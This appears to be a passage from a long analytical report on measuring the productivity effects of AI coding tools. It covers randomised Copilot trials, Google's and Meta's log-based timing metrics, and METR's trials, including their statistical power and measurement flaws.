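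The 26% estimate applies to developers who adopted Copilot because they were given access, and many who were given access did not adopt it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers given access signed up in the first two weeks. Two reminder emails in February 2023 helped raise the share to 42.5%. By April, however, developers in the control group were asking for Copilot, and Microsoft ended the experiment early.

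The researchers estimate the effect of using Copilot by dividing the difference in output between the groups by the difference in adoption. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, the group with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than the control group. Access raised adoption by an average of about 18 percentage points, so the estimated effect of use is 3.9 divided by 0.18, or about 22%. This method works if access affected output only through the use of Copilot. The division also magnifies the noise, and the interval around the estimate runs from about −21% to 65%.

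For their main estimates, Cui and colleagues reduced this problem by giving more weight to weeks in which the two groups differed most in adoption. This is sensible because weeks in which hardly anyone used Copilot provide little evidence of its effect. But the weighting also matters a good deal to the result, since the combined gain without it is 19%, with an interval from −11% to 48%. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

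They also report on an earlier Accenture experiment, which the company abandoned in 2023 after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 who remained, the estimated effect on pull requests was −39%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large gain. Including this experiment would lower the combined figure from 26% to 21%.

The evidence on quality is mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot. At Accenture, developers compiled their code 92% more often, but the success rate of those compilations fell by 17%. The developers may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and then compiling to check whether they worked. That isn't necessarily bad, but a count of compilations would have greatly exaggerated the gain.

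### Later studies inside companies

Jenna Butler, who also co-wrote SPACE, ran a smaller randomised trial with Suh and colleagues at a large software company (*Dear Diary*, 2024). The trial combined telemetry with surveys and daily diaries. For three weeks, 35 developers used Copilot for the first time while 29 worked without it. The researchers compared each group's telemetry with its own records from the previous six weeks.

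The telemetry showed no significant change in pull requests, code changes or development time. But the new users' agreement that AI coding tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51 on a five-point scale. A manager who had only the survey or only the telemetry would therefore have reached a different conclusion about whether the tools helped. The diaries explain part of the difference, because many participants spent much of the three weeks on planning, support duty or holiday. The developers may also have valued things that the telemetry didn't capture, such as help with documentation or a quicker alternative to web searches.

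By 2026, Microsoft's researchers had turned to telemetry without random assignment. Heilman and colleagues, for example, compared the same engineers in different weeks. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied engineers who began using one of two command-line tools, Copilot CLI or Anthropic's Claude Code, in the week of 5 January. They used more than a year of earlier data to estimate how these engineers' output tracked that of engineers who never adopted either tool. From this they predicted what the adopters would have merged without the tools, and compared the prediction with what the adopters did merge.

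The estimated 24% increase in merged pull requests is on top of any gain from older AI tools, because Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors. The increase also lasted longer than a burst of enthusiasm would be expected to, at 29% in February and 20% in March and April, with overlapping intervals. But the comparison can't rule out that early adopters happened to start busier projects in January.

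Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared Copilot CLI with Claude Code. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in weeks without it, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. This is weak evidence that Copilot CLI is the better tool. Claude Code was available only to certain divisions and individuals, whose work may differ, and the researchers counted a week with one day of use the same as a week with five. They disclose that their employer sells Copilot.

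### Why the numbers differ

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Users with different acceptance rates | Survey score | Correlation of 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Peng and colleagues | Random groups, one task | Time to finish | 56% less | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | Random access at work | Completed pull requests | 26% more | 6% to 46% more |
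| Butler and colleagues | Random access for three weeks | Telemetry | No significant change | Not given |
| Heilman and colleagues | Same engineers, weeks of heavy use and no use | Completed pull requests | 40.5% more | 37% to 44% more |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early adopters and a forecast | Merged pull requests | 24% more | 14.5% to 33.7% more |

Some of the disagreement comes from the units. Peng and colleagues found a 56% cut in time, which means that a programmer could write about 2.3 such servers in the time that one used to take, a 126% rise in output per hour. Cui and colleagues found 26% more pull requests, which means about 21% less time for each if working hours stay the same. The gap between the two results is therefore larger than the gap between 56% and 26%.

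Much of that gap arises because developers spend only a small share of the working day coding. As noted earlier, a saving of 56% on all new code would free only about 8% of the day. Extending the saving to testing and debugging would free at most 17%. Developers who spent the freed time on more work of the same kind would complete about 9% to 20% more pull requests. That range lies inside Cui and colleagues' interval, so the large gain on one coding task is compatible with the moderate gain at work.

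The studies also cover different groups of people. Peng and colleagues paid freelancers to work quickly. Cui and colleagues estimate the effect on employees who accepted an offer of Copilot, which may be larger or smaller than the effect on colleagues who ignored it. Heilman and colleagues' 40.5% applies only to weeks of heavy use. The studies also test different versions of the tool against different alternatives. In 2022 the control group mostly had no AI assistant, whereas the engineers in the 2026 study of command-line tools had already used Copilot for several years.

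Chance may explain some of the remaining variation. The intervals from the randomised experiments are so wide that three companies with the same true gain could easily have produced estimates of 18%, 27% and 54%.

### How many developers a trial needs

Even with nearly 5,000 developers, the combined estimate ranged from 6% to 46%, because the number of pull requests developers complete each week varies so much. Before the Microsoft experiment, developers completed an average of 0.86 a week with a standard deviation of about 1.49, and in most weeks a typical developer completed none. At Accenture the average was 0.13, or about one every eight weeks.

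A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% risk of announcing an effect when there is none. To count as significant, the estimated difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of clearing that bar, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. With two groups of n developers, the standard error of the difference is the standard deviation multiplied by √(2/n). Solving for n gives:

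n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If the standard deviation equals the mean and the company wants to detect a 10% gain, the standard deviation is ten times the difference. n is then 2 × 7.85 × 100, or about 1,570 developers in each group. Detecting a gain half as large would require four times as many developers.

| True gain | Developers per group if the standard deviation equals the mean | Developers per group with Microsoft's weekly variation |
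| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 6,280 | 18,800 |
| 10% | 1,570 | 4,700 |
| 20% | 390 | 1,180 |
| 50% | 63 | 190 |

The last column assumes a one-week trial. A longer trial averages out good and bad weeks, but not lasting differences between developers, such as those between a junior programmer and a manager who rarely codes.

A firm or an AI laboratory with 300 engineers could put 150 in each group of a trial. If the standard deviation equals the mean, it could reliably detect only gains of about 32% or more. If the true gain were 10%, the trial would have about a 14% chance of finding a significant effect. An estimate has to reach about 23% to be significant in a trial of this size, so a company that did find a significant gain would announce one more than twice as large as the real one. By the same arithmetic, Butler and colleagues, with 64 developers, could reliably detect only a gain of about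 70% or more, although their use of earlier telemetry should have helped somewhat.

If only 60% of the developers with access use the tool, a 10% gain for users becomes a 6% difference between the groups, which raises the required sample size from 1,570 to about 4,360 per group. Assigning whole teams at random, as Microsoft did for some of its developers, also tends to raise the required sample size, because teammates' output rises and falls together.

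A smaller company can get more from its data by adjusting for each developer's past output. If last quarter's pull requests have a correlation of 0.7 with this quarter's, the company needs about 800 developers per group instead of 1,570. It can also randomise tasks instead of people, so that each developer works both with and without the tool. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a trial of this kind, in which the developers also estimated in advance how long each task would take. Those estimates help researchers account for differences in task difficulty.

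Very large gains are much easier to detect. If a tool doubled the number of pull requests, about 40 engineers per group would be enough, even if the standard deviation also doubled. But the laboratory might struggle to find 40 engineers willing to give up the tool. Microsoft's control group was already asking for Copilot in early 2023, when it did little more than complete code.

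## How Google and Meta measure developer time from logs

Weekly pull request counts vary so much that only a very large company can use them to detect a moderate gain. A company can instead time the work behind each pull request, which lets it compare thousands of individual changes, including those the same developer made with and without a tool. Researchers already often measure time, but half of the time-based markers that Wittig and colleagues found rely on people's perceptions. Google and Meta estimate time from telemetry instead, though this also involves a fair amount of guesswork.

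### From clicks to hours

*Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs* (Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, 2020) describes InSession, Google's system for collecting records from more than 100 tools, including editors, the build system, the code review tool, email and calendars. Each record, or event, includes the developer and the time. Many also include a task label, such as the number of a changelist, Google's term for a pull request.

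InSession puts all of a developer's events in order and groups them into sessions. An event joins the current session if it happens on the same day and within ten minutes of the previous event, and if the event and the session share a task label or both have none. InSession counts only events that a person starts, so a scheduled overnight job doesn't add working time.

| Time | Event | Task label |
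| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:00 | Opens a colleague's pull request | A |
| 9:04 | Searches the code | None |
| 9:09 | Writes a review comment | A |
| 9:12 | Saves a file of her own | B |
| 9:18 | Saves it again | B |
| 9:45 | Saves it again | B |

The search has no label, but it falls between two events for pull request A, so InSession merges all three into a nine-minute review session. The first two saves form a six-minute coding session. The next gap lasts 27 minutes, which is over the ten-minute limit, so InSession assigns it to no task and starts a new session at 9:45. The developer may have spent the gap thinking about the code or taking a break, and the logs would look the same either way. A longer limit would count more of both as time on a task.

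The time for each activity is the total length of its sessions. Coding time comes from sessions in which the developer saves files, and reviewing time from sessions in which she reads other people's changes. "Shepherding" time is the time a change's author spends dealing with reviewers' comments. Meeting time comes from the calendar and excludes private appointments and meetings with more than 15 people.

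Jaspan and colleagues checked the log-based results against diaries that 25 engineers kept for one working day. On a scale from −1 to 1, agreement between the diaries and the logs was 0.84 for email, 0.81 for reviewing, 0.74 for meetings, 0.70 for looking things up and 0.69 for coding. It was only 0.45 for development time, which covers all development activities. The mismatches came from tools without logs, unscheduled meetings, multitasking and forgotten diary entries.

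The researchers considered the coding, reviewing and look-up times accurate enough to use. That seems fair for comparing large groups, but the test was somewhat generous. They had no outside standard for good agreement, so they used the email and meeting scores as the benchmark. They also took the 13 participants whose logs and diaries agreed least, showed them both records side by side, let them make corrections, and then recalculated the scores.

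Changes to the logging can look like changes in behaviour. After Google began recording when reviewers switched into and out of the review tool, measured review activity rose by about two hours per engineer per week. A company that made the same change in the month it bought an AI tool might wrongly conclude that AI-generated code takes much longer to review.

### Goals, then signals, then metrics

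A company with logs from 100 tools can easily find a number that supports whatever it wants to do. *Measuring Engineering Productivity* describes how Jaspan's team at Google tries to prevent this. Before measuring anything, the team asks what decision depends on the result and whether a bad result would change that decision. Most proposed projects stop at this step because the people asking for them have already decided what to do.

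If a project goes ahead, the team first writes down its goals without mentioning any metric. For each goal, it names a signal, which is something that would be true if the company had reached the goal, and then looks for a metric that approximates the signal. Google used this method to examine "readability", a certification that an engineer knows the style and best practices of a programming language. Hundreds of engineers spent time reviewing candidates' code, and some of their colleagues thought the process was a hazing ritual.

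| Goal | Signal | Metric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers work faster | Reviewers need less time for certified engineers' changes | Median review time in the logs |
| Engineers write better code | Certified engineers rate their own code more highly | Share who are satisfied with their code in a survey |
| Engineers value the process | They consider it worthwhile | Share who say so in a survey |

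The second row has no log metric because the team didn't trust any of the available ones to capture code quality. If the team had started from what the logs contain, it would have missed that gap, a mistake Jaspan compares to looking for lost keys only under the streetlight.

The team also checks whether it has overlooked any trade-offs among quality, attention, intellectual complexity, speed and satisfaction. One member often pointed out, for example, that Google could make reviews very fast by abolishing them. SPACE has a similar purpose, but Google's method makes it harder to change metrics after seeing the results, because everyone has already agreed on each metric's purpose.

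In about 200,000 code reviews, C++ reviewers spent 4.5% less time on a change if its author was certified, while the difference for Java was not statistically significant. Certified authors spent 10.5% less time responding to comments in C++ and 10.0% less in Java. Google kept the certification process. The analysis adjusted for the size of each change and the author's time at the company, but it had to assume that authors' changes were equally good before and after certification.

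Jaspan's team also uses surveys to find faults in the logs. It once calculated how long engineers typically wait for a build, the step that turns source code into a runnable program. When the team asked engineers about builds they had apparently just started, some replied that they hadn't started any. Automated tools had started those builds and nobody was waiting for them, so the team removed such builds from the metric. Jaspan writes that when log data at Google conflicts with engineers' reports, the logs have usually been measuring the wrong thing. In DX's *How Google Measures Developer Productivity*, she adds that a survey question about speed may also cover far more than the one step a log records.

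### The same engineer at two points in time

Google also combines logs and surveys to study what makes engineers productive. In *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?*, Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022) used two sets of answers, collected nine months apart, from each of 2,139 engineers. The engineers rated their own productivity from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared changes in the rating with changes in 39 possible causes, from build times to satisfaction with code quality.

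Their model, slightly simplified, is:

productivity = fixed traits of the engineer + effect of the period + b × factor + noise

Fixed traits include education and natural speed, and the effect of the period covers anything that affects everyone, such as a bonus. Subtracting an engineer's first observation from the second gives:

change in productivity = change in the period effect + b × change in the factor + change in noise

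Comparing each developer with themselves over time cancels out their fixed traits, even those nobody has measured. Suppose Ines and Tom work at the ferry company. In spring, Ines uses an AI tool for ten hours a week and takes four hours per pull request, while Tom uses it for two hours and takes six. Comparing the two suggests that eight more hours of AI use a week save two hours per pull request. By autumn, Tom also uses the tool for ten hours a week, and he takes five and a half hours per pull request. Ines's numbers haven't changed, so there is no sign of a general speed-up. The extra AI use seems to have saved Tom half an hour, and the other hour and a half seems to be a lasting difference between him and Ines.

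Tom may still have gained a mentor or moved to an easier project over the summer, and subtraction doesn't remove causes that change over time. The same limitation applies to comparing Microsoft engineers' weeks of heavy Copilot use with their own weeks of no use.

Cheng and colleagues linked 16 of the 39 factors to productivity. They used a lenient 10% significance threshold, at which about four factors would pass by chance even if none mattered. Satisfaction with the quality of a project's code had the largest standardised effect, and time spent in meetings showed no clear link. The five strongest factors all came from survey answers. An engineer who was happier at work the second time she was surveyed might rate both the code and her own productivity more highly, which would create a link between the two ratings.

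The researchers therefore repeated the test for code quality with log data from 3,389 engineers. They reported that median coding time per change was about 10% lower after satisfaction with code quality went from the lowest rating to the highest. They found no effect in the other direction and concluded that better code makes engineers more productive. This is better evidence than two survey answers, but it doesn't clearly show that coding time fell after quality improved, because the periods used to measure the two both start in the third quarter of 2018 and overlap for three quarters out of four. In the test for the opposite direction, the published dates show the period for the supposed effect ending before the one for the supposed cause, which may be a misprint.

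They also checked whether engineers' ratings agree with the logs. A model that used six log metrics to predict who felt productive had 83% precision and 99% recall. That is, 83% of the engineers it labelled productive had said they were, and it found 99% of those who had said so. These scores show little unless we know what share of all the engineers felt productive. If 83% did, a model that labelled everyone productive would also have 83% precision, with 100% recall.

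### Diff Authoring Time

Meta wanted a single number that it could use in experiments on its own tools. Beller, Park and colleagues (2025), in *What’s DAT?*, define Diff Authoring Time, or DAT, as the active working time that goes into one diff, Meta's name for a pull request. The calculation has four main steps:

1. The operating system records which window is in front and whether the developer is using the mouse or keyboard. Periods without input don't count.
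2. The version control system records each commit.
3. DAT assigns the active time before a commit to that commit, since the commit saves the work done in that time.
4. Each diff has a list of its commits, so DAT adds up their times.

If a developer works from 10:00 to 10:40, takes a break, works again from 10:55 to 11:10 and then commits, DAT counts 55 minutes for the diff. Some tools, such as database consoles, have no connection to commits. For an approved list of these tools, DAT also counts activity within a few minutes before work already matched to a diff.

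A person can have only one window in front at a time, so no minute counts toward two diffs by the same author. An earlier Meta metric measured the time from the start of coding until a diff was merged. It included waiting, and it counted the same hour twice if a developer had two diffs in progress.

Researchers recorded developers' screens for about 20 diffs, and DAT was on average within 5% of the time they counted by hand. In some cases where the two disagreed, the video showed that DAT was right and the person counting had missed a quick switch between windows. Developers also estimated their time on 968 diffs just after finishing them. Their estimates were slightly higher than DAT, which is plausible because DAT can't capture meetings or sketches on paper. DAT also leaves out coding that never ends up in a diff. This could be a serious omission when measuring AI tools, because an hour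 spent on AI code that the developer then throws away adds nothing to DAT.

Meta says it never uses DAT to evaluate people. It has used the metric in more than 20 studies of tools and working methods, three of which Beller and colleagues describe.

**Typed mocks.** A mock is a stand-in that lets developers test one part of a program without running the rest, for example a made-up customer record in place of a database. With Meta's old mocks, developers often didn't find out that a mock had the wrong form until automated tests failed. Typed mocks show the error in the editor. Meta converted a random half of the mocks that it could convert automatically. Over three weeks in 2024, diffs that touched only converted files took about 14% less time than diffs that touched only unconverted ones. This is the strongest of the three studies, but the groups may not have been quite equal. About 18% of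 all mocks were too unusual to convert, and files containing them probably couldn't count as fully converted. If those files are harder to work on, the comparison exaggerates the gain.

**The React compiler.** React is Meta's framework for building user interfaces. Developers used to write extra code to stop a page from redrawing parts that hadn't changed, but a new compiler now does this for them. Diffs that relied on the compiler took 33% less time, after adjustment for the number of lines, the developer's experience and other differences. Meta didn't assign the compiler at random, so developers may have kept the manual method for their most complicated pages, which would exaggerate the gain. The adjustment for lines could instead hide part of the gain, because the compiler saves time partly by letting developers write fewer lines.

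**Shared code.** Some frameworks let developers write a feature once for several apps. Meta estimated how long separate versions would have taken from the average diff authoring time (DAT) of similar diffs for each app. If a shared diff takes one hour and four separate ones would have taken three, the saving is two hours. Meta estimated a saving of more than 50% across two frameworks. This assumes that developers would have built every version, and that building one would not have made the next any faster.

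Small improvements to tools often had no significant effect on DAT. This could mean that they didn't help or that DAT is too noisy to show the benefit.

Microsoft, by contrast, began looking for ways to increase coding time after *Mind the Gap* (2020), a study at the company, found that it was the process measure most closely related to how productive developers felt. The two companies' goals are compatible, because Microsoft wanted more hours of coding in a day and Meta wanted fewer hours per change. But a dashboard labelled "coding time" could make the same AI tool look like a success at one company and a failure at the other.

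### Google's trial of AI features

In the summer of 2024, Paradis and colleagues used logs to time engineers in a randomised trial at Google. They asked 96 full-time engineers to add the same message-logging service to an unfamiliar change of ten files and 474 lines. Half had to switch on three AI features, and the other half had to switch them off. The features completed code, adjusted pasted code and wrote code from a description. The researchers counted the time engineers spent in the editor and in related tools such as code search.

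Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes taken by those without it. The better-known 21% reduction comes from a statistical model that compares times proportionally and adjusts for differences between the engineers. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more. Taking 21% less time corresponds to completing about 27% more such tasks per hour.

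The proportional difference was statistically significant without any adjustment (p = 0.038) but not with the adjustment (p = 0.086). By chance, 44% of the AI group usually coded for at least five hours a day, compared with 28% of the other group, and such people tended to finish faster anyway. The features probably helped, but 96 people were too few to establish by how much. The researchers were also testing their own company's tools, and the task was short enough to finish in an afternoon.

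Google's later public figures are harder to interpret. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers then approved it. This share doesn't measure how long a change takes. It would be 75% if engineers wrote as much code by hand as they did before AI and the total quadrupled, or if the total stayed the same and they wrote a quarter as much by hand.

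By October, Pichai was saying that the share of code written by AI was no longer relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz sentido no Google*).

### When agents do the typing

Both InSession and DAT rest on the assumptions that a developer works on one thing at a time and leaves traces in the logs while doing so. Either assumption can fail when she works with agents. Suppose the ferry company's developer has three changes to make, each of which would take two hours by hand. She spends ten minutes instructing an agent for each one. The three agents run in parallel for 90 minutes each while she is in a meeting, and she then spends 20 minutes checking each result.

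| Measure | By hand | With three agents | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her active time per change | 120 minutes | 30 minutes | −75% |
| Average time from start to finish of a change | 120 minutes | 130 minutes | +8% |
| Time until all three are finished | 360 minutes | 160 minutes | −56% |

The second row rises because finished changes wait while she checks the others. All three rows are correct, so the company has to decide which one it means by "faster". It should look at the first row if developers' attention is the scarce resource, and the last if a customer is waiting for all three changes.

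The logs may not provide even these numbers. DAT would count 20 minutes of careful reading as a break if she barely touched the mouse, while three typed sentences could produce a thousand lines of code. It could also assign her reading time to the wrong diff if the second agent commits while she is reading the first agent's work. If InSession counts files saved by an agent as her activity, an agent that saves every few minutes could give her an hour of coding time while she is at lunch. If it doesn't, a morning of supervising agents could go almost unrecorded. Google's automated builds caused a small version of this problem years earlier.

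Beller and colleagues expected agents to make DAT look worse at first, because they were slower than a developer doing the same steps. That would be true for a developer who watches the agent work. If she leaves her desk, DAT no longer counts the waiting time and so improves, even though the agent is no faster. A change in developers' habits could therefore be mistaken for a change in the tool. METR had similar trouble with the time records of developers who ran several agents at once.

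### How companies are adapting

Meta plans to extend DAT from diffs to documents and other tasks, and to connect it directly to more tools. On a podcast quoted by LeadDev, Beller said that a metric should evolve while its definition stays the same. That is difficult in practice. An interview with him by Aviator, which sells tools for software teams, covers six versions of DAT. Old and new figures are comparable only if Meta recalculates the old ones. DORA's new definition of recovery time creates the same problem.

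*Software development is a team sport* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a log metric for collaboration, built at Google and paired with survey questions about how well a team works together. This could help if developers spend less time typing and more time coordinating, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to time agents that run in parallel.

Uber first tracked who used its AI tools and how often, then tried to estimate their impact and financial return. In a talk summarised by DX, Uber's Ty Smith and Abhishek Tibrewal explain that "developer years saved" failed as a measure of return and that they had to rethink their metrics again because of agents. One weakness of the measure is that the saved hours are scattered across everyone's week. If 1,000 developers each save two hours of a 40-hour week, the company can report 50 developer years saved per year, but it won't have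 50 developers free for other work. Some of the saved hours may also go into checking AI code.

Atlassian, which sells a coding agent called Rovo Dev, recommends judging AI by speed, efficiency, quality and satisfaction. Its guide, *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* (software development life cycle), draws on a framework from DX. A company that follows the guide still has to decide whose time to measure when assessing speed.

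Beller recommends combining logs with surveys. If the logs show no activity for half an hour, a developer can say whether she was reading an agent's code or eating lunch. Her estimate of how long the work would have taken without the agent may be much less reliable.

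## METR's trials of AI tools on real tasks

The best evidence of how wrong such estimates can be comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which developers recorded how long their tasks took with and without AI, and estimated how much time AI had saved them. They estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%, but their records showed that tasks took 19% longer with it.

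### How the 2025 trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The developers knew these projects well, having averaged five years and 1,500 commits on them. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed tasks that the project needed anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Every task then went through the same steps:

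1. The developer forecast how long it would take with AI and without it.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI.
3. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen, and opened a pull request.
4. Other contributors reviewed it, and the developer made any corrections and reported the total working time.

On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could not use any generative AI, including Copilot's code completion.

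Developers defined each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one job into three pull requests. METR's researchers raise this concern about earlier experiments that counted output, including the one by Cui and colleagues.

The developers finished 136 tasks with AI and 110 without it, at an average of two hours each. The raw average times differed by 34%, but the AI tasks also happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the forecasts. METR corrected for this with a regression, which in slightly simplified form is:

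log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI) + noise

Here "AI" is 1 for tasks with AI and 0 for the others. The logarithm turns a percentage change into a fixed addition, so a ten-minute fix and a six-hour feature can contribute to the same estimate. The estimate of b was about 0.174, and e^0.174 is about 1.19, which gives the 19% increase in time. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been trivial or large.

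### Perceived and measured speed

| Estimate | Change in time with AI |
| --- | --- |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers before each task | −24% |
| The developers' belief after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed that AI cut the time to 80 minutes, but it actually increased it to 119. Months of working both with and without AI hardly changed this belief.

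The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would be long, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they misjudged how much difference AI made, which is harder to judge because nobody did the same task twice. A developer who finishes a task with AI knows roughly how long it took, but has to imagine how long it would have taken without it. Most surveys on AI and productivity ask people to make this same comparison.

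The screen recordings suggest one reason for the error. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the output and doing nothing visible. Some said the work took less effort, and developers may have mistaken less effort for less time, though the trial can't confirm this.

If a manager had surveyed the developers and counted their lines of code, both measures would have wrongly suggested that AI sped up the work. Developers wrote 47% more lines with AI, relative to the forecast size of the task. Since the tasks also took 19% longer, they wrote roughly a quarter more lines per hour of actual work.

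A survey can therefore be wrong about even the direction of an effect, and a larger sample doesn't help if most people make the same mistake. But the trial's result can't be used to correct other surveys. According to METR, it is the only known study to compare survey answers and experimental results for the same people and the same measure. Nobody knows whether other developers, with other tools, overestimate their gains by 40 percentage points, by five or not at all.

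### Why AI slowed these developers down

The slowdown is odd because developers were free to ignore the AI. If they had stopped using it whenever it wasted their time, it should have slowed them down little, if at all. METR thinks overconfidence is part of the explanation, since people who believe a tool saves them 20% of their time will keep using it.

METR examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five: overconfidence, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of the code, the AI's unreliability, and its lack of access to knowledge that developers never write down. One participant explained that the model had no information showing that a particular line had to stay because of an unusual case involving old data.

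Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to get AI to solve a problem, then threw everything away and did it by hand. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and more than half often had to make major changes to it. In the recorded tasks with AI, checking and cleaning up its output took about 9% of the time, and waiting for it took another 4%.

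The slowdown also seemed larger on the kinds of tasks that developers had done many times before. AI could help a lot on unfamiliar tasks. One developer who had never used a certain feature of the version control system thought AI had saved three hours, though this gain was also self-reported. METR warns against relying on any single comparison of this kind, because dividing 246 tasks into subgroups leaves little data in each.

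### Objections to the trial

Many critics suspected that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before. METR replies that those who had used it slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and that it saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. This counts against a quick learning effect, but METR accepts that someone with a thousand hours of practice might have been faster with AI.

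The choice of tasks is another weak point. METR asked developers to break up anything longer than two hours, so the tasks were at the small end of their normal work. The tasks also excluded design discussions and reviews of other people's code. METR thinks this could bias the results in either direction, since small, well-defined tasks suit AI but experts also finish them quickly. One participant later wrote about keeping some daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, which would make AI look worse than it was.

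Hourly pay gave developers a reason to work slowly, but it applied equally to both conditions. A bonus for each finished task might have been worse, because it would have rewarded them for rushing or splitting up their work.

METR largely agrees that the setting was unusual. Few programmers have spent five years on a million-line codebase that they know better than almost anyone, under reviewers who insist on thorough tests and documentation. METR says the same tools might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code. It doesn't claim that AI slowed down most developers, even in early 2025.

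Ben Recht, who has long criticised how researchers use statistical tests, writes in *Are developers finally out of a job* (2025) that he thinks METR's error bars "are made up", although he found some of its observations of the developers interesting.

METR's interval doesn't allow for the possibility that a trial with other projects and developers would have a different true effect. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a 2026 reanalysis, uses collections of medical and economic trials to estimate how much studies of the same question usually differ, and applies that variation to METR's result. It puts the probability that AI slowed developers down on average across such studies between 66% and 79%. Under one set of assumptions, the average effect could plausibly be anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more.

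Those ranges depend heavily on the borrowed data, because a single trial contains no information about how much trials vary. Still, the reanalysis is a good reason not to treat 19% as a fact about developers in general. It weakens the finding about perception less, because METR compared beliefs and recorded times within the same group of people.

The slowdown was also measured with tools from February to June 2025, and current tools are far more capable. Even then, METR had early evidence that an agent working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a task correctly, though it left out tests or documentation that the project required. The researchers wrote that developers in the same setting might soon see a large speed-up.

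### Why the follow-up broke down

METR started a second trial in August 2025 to see how the effect had changed. It brought back 10 of the original developers and recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. The developers completed more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were too unreliable to show how much AI was helping.

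The design was nearly the same as before, but many developers now worked with agents such as Claude Code and Codex. A growing share said they didn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out even a few such tasks can greatly change the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take two hours with AI or 20 without it. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the developer holds back those two tasks, the trial will measure no speedup.

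| | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten tasks | 56 | 20 | 64% |
| The eight tasks she submits | 16 | 16 | 0% |

A trial of the eight tasks would correctly conclude that AI made no difference to them, and would miss a saving of 36 hours.

METR (2026) nevertheless published the estimates, which are easiest to read next to the earlier estimate. A minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

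| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither would establish a gain even if the trial had gone well. The intervals also don't account for the missing people and tasks. METR lists several flaws, and most of those with a clear direction make the measured gain too small.

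| Flaw | Likely effect on the estimated gain | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some developers refused to take part | Too low | The trial lost people who expected the most from AI |
| Developers held back tasks | Too low | The missing tasks were those where they expected AI to help most |
| Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour | Probably too low | Lower pay made it easier to refuse or to hold back tasks |
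| Some didn't finish their no-AI tasks | Probably too low | If they gave up on the longest ones, the rest make work without AI look quick |
| Some ran several agents at once | Unclear | They could count too much waiting time or too little supervision |
| The quality of the work differed | Unclear | AI could save time through sloppier code, or use time on extra tests |

The fourth flaw is that one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. This directly undermines the randomisation and leaves that developer's data with no comparison between work done with and without AI.

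Using several agents makes it hard to attribute time to a task, which is also a problem for InSession and DAT. While an agent worked, a developer often turned to an unrelated task and then had to decide which of the two the last half hour belonged to. The trial relied on developers' own time records, so it had no way to resolve this.

METR concludes that the estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain, and thinks developers were likely getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year before. That seems right, but it rests partly on conversations with the developers, and the first trial showed that developers' impressions can be far off. METR also notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been missing, which limits the bias somewhat. But that minority probably includes the heaviest users, who matter most for forecasting what AI will soon do for everyone else.

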